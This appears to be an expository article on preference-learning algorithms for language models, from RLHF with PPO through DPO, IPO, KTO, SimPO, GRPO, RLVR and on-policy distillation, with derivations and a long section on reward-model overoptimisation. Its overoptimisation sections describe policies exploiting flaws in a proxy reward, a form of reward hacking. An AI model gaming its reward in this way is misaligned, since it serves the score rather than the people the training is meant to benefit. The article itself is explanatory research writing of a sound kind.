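# Why known failure modes return when preference-learning algorithms change

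## How preference learning works, and the order in which its methods appeared

Preference learning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgments that one answer is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad. It usually comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Researchers have replaced the algorithms for this stage every year or two, usually naming a weakness in the older method that the new one would remove. Several of the new methods later turned out to share other weaknesses with the older ones, which researchers sometimes reported as new. This is less surprising because, mathematically, many of the methods changed less than their names suggest.

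### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The usual unit of data is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Researchers ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers in early experiments could not give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

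Most methods turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper. It gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and ties the chance of winning a comparison to the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad r_i = r(x,y_i)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how likely one player is to beat the other.

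The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. The model also puts all answers on one scale, so it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles, along with disagreement between annotators, among the ways real preferences break the assumption.

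Fitting a reward model then means choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make the recorded judgments most likely, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\phi)\big], \qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

### The KL-regularised objective and its exact solution

A reward model only scores text. To get a model that writes high-scoring text, developers adjust the policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. They also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

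$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to preserve some randomness in the policy and to keep it in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style experiments, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the KL term also kept the text coherent and on topic.

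This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof takes one substitution. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

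So the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, and one has a reward higher by 1. The better answer then gets 73% of their combined probability with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

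Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers can either approach $\pi^*$ through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error, or rearrange the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels.

### RLHF with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by trial and error. Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in June 2017, asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. They wanted to replace hand-written reward functions, which are hard to specify for a task such as scrambling an egg, without requiring much human feedback. Their system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. They used the reinforcement learning algorithms A2C and TRPO. Ziegler and colleagues instead used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm now most closely associated with RLHF,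 when they extended the method to language in September 2019. They were aiming at tasks where a programmed score poorly reflects what people want. They tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 5,000 human comparisons, and judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-stage recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

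1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The result served as both the starting policy and the reference model.
2. Reward modelling. For each of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The team fitted a reward model of 6 billion parameters to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
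3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 prompts without labels, the policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the policy. The team subtracted a KL penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising after quality has stopped improving.

PPO works with advantages. The advantage $A_t$ of a token is how much better things went after it than a second network, the value network, had predicted. If $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, PPO maximises the average of

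$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clipping takes away the gain from moving a token's probability by more than a small fraction $\epsilon$ in one round.

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word on a web page, which differs from following a user's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix this mismatch with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3.

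PPO-based RLHF is cumbersome to run. It normally involves four networks (policy, reference, reward and value), and the policy must generate new answers throughout training. These demands motivated the replacements that researchers proposed in 2023.

### AI feedback in place of human labels

An earlier change kept the algorithm but replaced the labellers with a model. In December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which describes a method with two phases. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. Then a model compares pairs of answers using one of the principles, and the developers train a preference model on those comparisons and run reinforcement learning as before.

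Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes its name from the second phase of Constitutional AI, which is RLHF with an AI model supplying the preferences. The model's preferences replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wanted to supervise models with far fewer human labels and to end the evasiveness of earlier assistants, which tended to refuse without explanation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining human contribution on harmlessness as a text rubric for the model's annotations. RLAIF keeps the reward model and the KL penalty.

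### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. Their objection to RLHF was that it is "a complex and often unstable procedure", with several models to train and constant sampling from the policy. DPO reaches the same objective by rearranging the exact solution given above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

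The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and with it goes the sum that nobody could compute. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains only the policy and the reference model. Write $s(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer $y$, which is the amount by which training has raised its log-probability. Choosing the policy that makes the recorded preferences most likely then gives the DPO loss:

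$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, s(y)$ now serves as the reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start, when policy and reference are identical, every pair has weight one half. The weight is higher for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and close to zero for pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues reported that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

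DPO training needs two networks and a fixed file of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. According to a book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DPO's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO accept any reward, including one that a program computes.

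### One loss with several choices of $g$

Other researchers soon proposed relatives of DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the whole family, which they call direct alignment algorithms, as a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

Here $s$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO, so the number $h$ measures how far training has shifted the balance between the two answers towards the preferred one. The methods differ in the convex function $g$:

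- DPO: $g(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$
- IPO: $g(z) = (z-1)^2$
- SLiC: $g(z) = \max(0,\, 1-z)$

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that DPO, IPO and SLiC use the logistic, squared and hinge losses, which statisticians had used for decades to sort items into two classes. Nobody had yet built a preference method on other textbook losses, such as the exponential loss. The three losses behave differently once the policy favours the right answer. DPO's loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin over the wrong answer widens. SLiC's is flat beyond a margin of 1. IPO's rises again if the margin overshoots its target, which pulls the policy back.

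SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, objected that PPO's extra networks can each be as large as the policy, that sampling slows every step, and that tuning it takes "niche expertise". Their original loss is not quite the member of the family above:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

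The SLiC-HF loss has a second term, ordinary supervised training on a target answer, that keeps the policy near its starting point. The method therefore needs no reference model, which saves the memory a frozen copy would need. In a human evaluation of Reddit summaries, raters preferred a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to OpenAI's earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%. The SLiC-HF model had trained on pairs ranked by an 11-billion-parameter model.

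IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) followed in October 2023 as a correction to DPO. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when one answer always wins. The Bradley-Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only from an infinite gap in reward, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer no probability, whatever the KL coefficient. This case is common in small samples, because a pair that people would split 80 to 20 may well look unanimous after a few labels. Azar and colleagues argued that in ordinary RLHF the reward model never quite fits such data, which protects the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

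Their remedy was to maximise the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, in place of the unbounded Bradley-Terry reward. Their KL coefficient is $\tau$, and the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

In the paper's simplest example, with two answers, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, DPO's optimum puts all the probability on the winner whatever the regularization strength $\tau$. IPO's optimum gives the winner $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$. The paper ran experiments on similarly small problems, with three or four possible answers, and left tests on language models to later work.

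Papers scale IPO's target margin differently, so their coefficients can't always be compared directly. The original loss sets a target of $1/(2\tau)$ for the unscaled gap $h$, as does *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, multiplies the gap by the coefficient first and sets the target at $1/2$. This gives the same optimum, as the analysis of IPO in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes explicit. The version with $g(z) = (z-1)^2$ sets a target of 1 for the gap scaled by $\beta$, so at the same coefficient its target for $h$ is twice as large. At a coefficient of 0.1, the target is $h = 5$ for the original loss and $h = 10$ for the $g$ version. Reaching the first target multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 150,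 and reaching the second multiplies them by about 22,000. The targets are the same if $\beta = 2\tau$.

### KTO and SimPO

DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all need pairs. In February 2024 Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, objected that pairs are scarce and expensive, while simple signals of approval or disapproval are plentiful. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization learns from single answers with a label of good or bad. With $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and a reference point $z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, its loss is

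$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. The shape comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. A good answer lowers the loss only if its probability rises by more than the policy's general drift. Estimating that drift exactly would require sampling, so the method approximates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The two weights let developers balance a dataset with far more labels of one kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing preference pairs into separate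 good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model they could discard up to 90% of the good examples and still do better than DPO.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen published in May 2024, keeps the pairs and drops the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

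where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer must lead. The log-probability of an answer is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so long answers have lower totals. Dividing by length turns the total into an average. Meng and colleagues' complaint about DPO was that its implicit reward depends on a reference model that plays no part when the finished model writes text, so training could rank a pair correctly while the model still found the worse answer more likely. Dropping the reference model also saves memory. ORPO, from March 2024, does without one too, by adding a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

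### Reinforcement learning returns

The next group of methods went back to sampling from the policy during training, with cheaper machinery or a different source of reward.

**GRPO.** Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. It removes PPO's value network, which is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end of an answer. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

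$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The loss puts this number into PPO's clipped formula for every token, and moves the KL penalty out of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{G}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\, S_i\right], \qquad S_i = \sum_{t} \Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)$$

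Here $S_i$ is a sum over the tokens of answer $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the number of those tokens.

The rewards in GRPO can come from a reward model, as they did in *DeepSeekMath*, or from a program.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward to 1 if an answer passes unit tests or matches a known solution, and to 0 otherwise. This program replaces the reward model on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named the method in *Tülu 3* in November 2024. DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*, a reasoning model that combined it with GRPO. DeepSeek said it avoided neural reward models in its reasoning runs because a policy may learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes extra computing power.

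**Rubric rewards.** Most requests have no answer that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, in *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025), extended the approach to medicine and science with a checklist for each prompt. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward can be the weighted share of items met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

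The checklist replaces the single score from a preference-trained reward model. The researchers described such models as hard to interpret and prone to relying on superficial features. A language model is still the judge, as in RLAIF, but it answers narrower questions.

**On-policy distillation.** Here a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. In a common version the loss is

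$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

which is the KL divergence from student to teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the method in June 2023, in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. It replaced fine-tuning on text that the teacher had written, which leaves a student unprepared for the situations that its own mistakes create. Wider use came in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in May that for its smaller Qwen3 models the method gave better results than reinforcement learning at about a tenth of the computing time, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, promoted it in October as a way to get feedback on every token where reinforcement learning gives one number per answer.

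In RLHF, maximising the KL-regularised reward is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the reweighted reference model that nobody can sample from. On-policy distillation minimises the same divergence, but with an existing model, the teacher, in place of $\pi^*$. The student therefore moves towards whatever the teacher learned in earlier training.

### The succession of methods

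New methods seldom replaced the old ones. The Tülu 3 team ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR on the same model. In their January 2026 guide for practitioners, Raheja and Pochhi compare PPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as current options. The dates below are for first publication, except where the entry describes later adoption.

| Date | Method | What it replaced | Weakness its authors meant to remove |
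|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Learning rewards from human comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | Hand-written reward functions | Many goals are too hard to specify in code |
| September 2019; March 2022 | PPO-based RLHF for language (Ziegler and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues) | Programmed text scores; supervised fine-tuning alone | Predicting text differs from doing what users want |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI and RLAIF | Human labels for harmlessness | Need for many human labels; evasive answers |
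| May 2023 | SLiC-HF (Zhao and colleagues) | PPO | Memory use, slow sampling, difficult tuning |
| May 2023 | DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | Separate reward model and reinforcement learning | Complexity and instability of RLHF |
| October 2023 | IPO (Azar and colleagues) | DPO's logistic loss | Overfitting when preferences look unanimous |
| February 2024 | KTO (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | Preference pairs | Scarcity and cost of pairs |
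| February 2024 | GRPO | PPO's value network | Memory and computing cost |
| May 2024 | SimPO | DPO's reference model | Mismatch between training reward and generation; memory use |
| November 2024; January 2025 | RLVR, from 2025 often with GRPO | Reward models, on checkable tasks | Exploitable and costly reward models |
| July 2025 | Rubric rewards | A single preference score | Opaque scores; RLVR's restriction to checkable tasks |
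| 2025 (method from June 2023) | On-policy distillation in wide use | Training on teacher-written text; some reinforcement learning | Unfamiliarity with own mistakes; one reward per answer |
| January 2026 | On-policy distillation from several specialist teachers (Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash) | One training run for all skills | Gains in one skill at the expense of another |

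## Overoptimisation, when the training score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation is training past the point where raising the proxy reward stops improving true quality. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, usually the output of a reward model. It replaces a judgment that would be too slow or costly to collect during training. Developers fit the reward model to a limited set of comparisons, so it scores some answers too highly, and further training shifts the policy towards those answers. Researchers first measured the effect in RLHF, then in DPO and related methods. They have since reported forms of it in iterated RLHF and in training with verifiable rewards.

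*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early case from OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. The team trained a range of policies with PPO, each with a different KL coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. Overoptimisation also occurred with ROUGE, a hand-written formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a lower level.

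### Scaling laws from a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve with human labels would be expensive because each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

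They optimised using best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stayed fixed and wrote $n$ answers, and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. With PPO, they mostly set the KL penalty to zero. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and picking from 60,000 gives 10.

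Two formulas fitted the gold score, with constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Each curve rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning (RL). Best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. RL loses it at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The RL formula cannot hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a stricter test than fitting existing data.

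The constants depend more on the reward model than on the policy. As the proxy grew, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, while in reinforcement learning $a$ could be held the same for every size. With a larger reward model, the gold score therefore peaks at a higher KL and reaches a higher value. The effect of data was less regular, and Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

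Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which is meant to limit overoptimisation in the standard recipe, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL, adding the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but did not change its gold score. They cautioned that this finding could be especially sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement or deterioration. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

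Why does quality fall, when it could simply level off? Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected true gain is a fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward, so noise of this kind can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Length, for example, may correlate with quality throughout that data but not outside it. They interpret $a$ as accounting for the loss from noise and $b$ for the failures on unfamiliar answers.

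The experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so its curves don't measure one source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Direct alignment algorithms show the same hump

Overoptimisation is usually explained as the result of a policy producing new answers throughout training, some of which a separate, imperfect reward model scores wrongly. DPO seemed exempt because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or new answers from the policy.

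In June 2024 Rafailov, who led the DPO paper, and colleagues tested whether the exemption was real. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained each size with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of the KL coefficient $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out posts.

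With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference model. It also fell within single runs when the KL budget was wide. Those runs did best after about 25% of the data, then got worse while KL kept growing. Of the model sizes tested, the 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and began to deteriorate almost at once. With 256 test posts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about three percentage points, so the evidence is the repeated rise and fall rather than any one dip. The researchers found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

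The 2022 RL formula, with win rate in place of gold reward, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't determine which formula describes it.

A developer watching a DPO run would have had little warning that quality was falling. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship between the win rate and the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. The training loss was no better a guide to the win rate. Correcting for answer length changed the win-rate curve, but it still rose and then fell.

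### A loss with many equally good solutions

Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to answers that the DPO loss does not constrain. In RLHF the KL penalty covers every answer the policy might write, so it penalises moving probability to an unfamiliar answer. The DPO loss depends only on $h$, the shift in balance between the two answers in each recorded pair. If training halves the probability of both, $h$ and the loss stay the same. The missing probability has to go to other answers, but the loss does not determine which ones.

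Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains two contradictory judgments, $y_1 \succ y_2$ and $y_2 \succ y_1$, and the third answer, $y_3$, never appears. With a uniform reference model the average DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

This is smallest at $h = 0$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Every policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability reaches that minimum:

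| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (unseen) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.693 |
| Unseen answer excluded | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Unseen answer dominant | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | 0.693 |

The original KL-regularised objective has exactly one solution for any given reward, but in this case the DPO loss has infinitely many, including policies that almost always produce an answer nobody has judged.

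We can write each comparison as a row with $+1$ for the preferred answer, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the rows gives a matrix with one column for every possible prompt-answer pair. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so the matrix has far more columns than rows. It is rank-deficient, so the policy's log-probabilities can change in many directions without affecting any recorded comparison.

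A loss that permits bad solutions does not necessarily produce them in practice. The researchers tested this by training a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They fine-tuned the network on three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data. How much moved, and where it went, varied between repeats of the same DPO run, as expected when the loss has no unique minimum.

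Azar and colleagues had already used the three-answer example's contradictory dataset in the paper that introduced IPO, as evidence in IPO's favour. They reported that DPO disregarded the reference model at every strength of regularisation, while IPO's probability for the unseen answer varied with that strength. Yet on these two judgments the pairwise IPO loss reduces to $h^2$ plus a constant, which leaves the third answer's probability just as unconstrained. An appendix to their paper states more generally that IPO, too, has infinitely many optima if the data omit an answer that the reference model can produce. In December 2023, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* raised this as an objection to IPO, noting that it limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probability of each.

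### When a preference looks certain

IPO was designed for a different weakness, which concerns answers that do appear in the data. As Azar and colleagues argued, a preference that looks unanimous makes DPO's optimum independent of the KL coefficient. The effect is easy to calculate for a single pair of answers that labellers judge many times. If a share $p$ of the labels favour the first answer, minimising each loss gives a target for $h$:

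$$h_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad h_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$$

The table gives the targets at $\beta = 0.1$. Each odds value is the factor by which training should multiply the reference model's odds of the first answer over the second.

| Labels favouring the first answer | DPO target for $h$ | DPO odds | IPO target for $h$ | IPO odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 58 | 1 | 2.7 |
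| 80% | 13.9 | about 1 million | 3 | 20 |
| 99% | 46 | about $9 \times 10^{19}$ | 4.9 | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 5 | 148 |

When one response is preferred 100% of the time, changing $\beta$ changes only how fast DPO widens the gap. When the gap $h$ reaches 5, where IPO stops widening it, the weight in DPO's gradient is still 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. Only the length of the training run then limits the gap, and Azar and colleagues acknowledged that early stopping could curb the overfitting.

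The dataset is tiny compared with the set of possible answers, so many answers appear only once or twice and never win a comparison. Azar and colleagues showed how this affects training, using a problem with three answers and one judgment for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put all its probability on the top answer at every regularisation coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when regularisation was strong.

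Language-model tests in 2024 partly confirmed them. At the same $\beta$, IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO or SLiC and was less prone to overoptimisation. The 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model showed little or no overoptimisation. The smaller IPO models still had the hump, and the 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, as it did under the other losses. Rafailov and colleagues used a version of IPO with twice the target in the table, so the original may restrain the policy more at the same coefficient.

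*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a fixed target can be too small to correct the reference model's ranking of two answers. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one. At a coefficient of 0.1, a perfect IPO fit improves the preferred answer's odds by a factor of 148, so the trained model still assigns the rejected answer nearly seven times the probability. Long answers can easily produce gaps this large because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens.

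Later descriptions of IPO sometimes overstate its benefits. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the argument for IPO's bounded preferences and concludes that IPO "resolves issues of over-optimization in DPO", but the 2024 experiments showed only a reduction that depended on model size.

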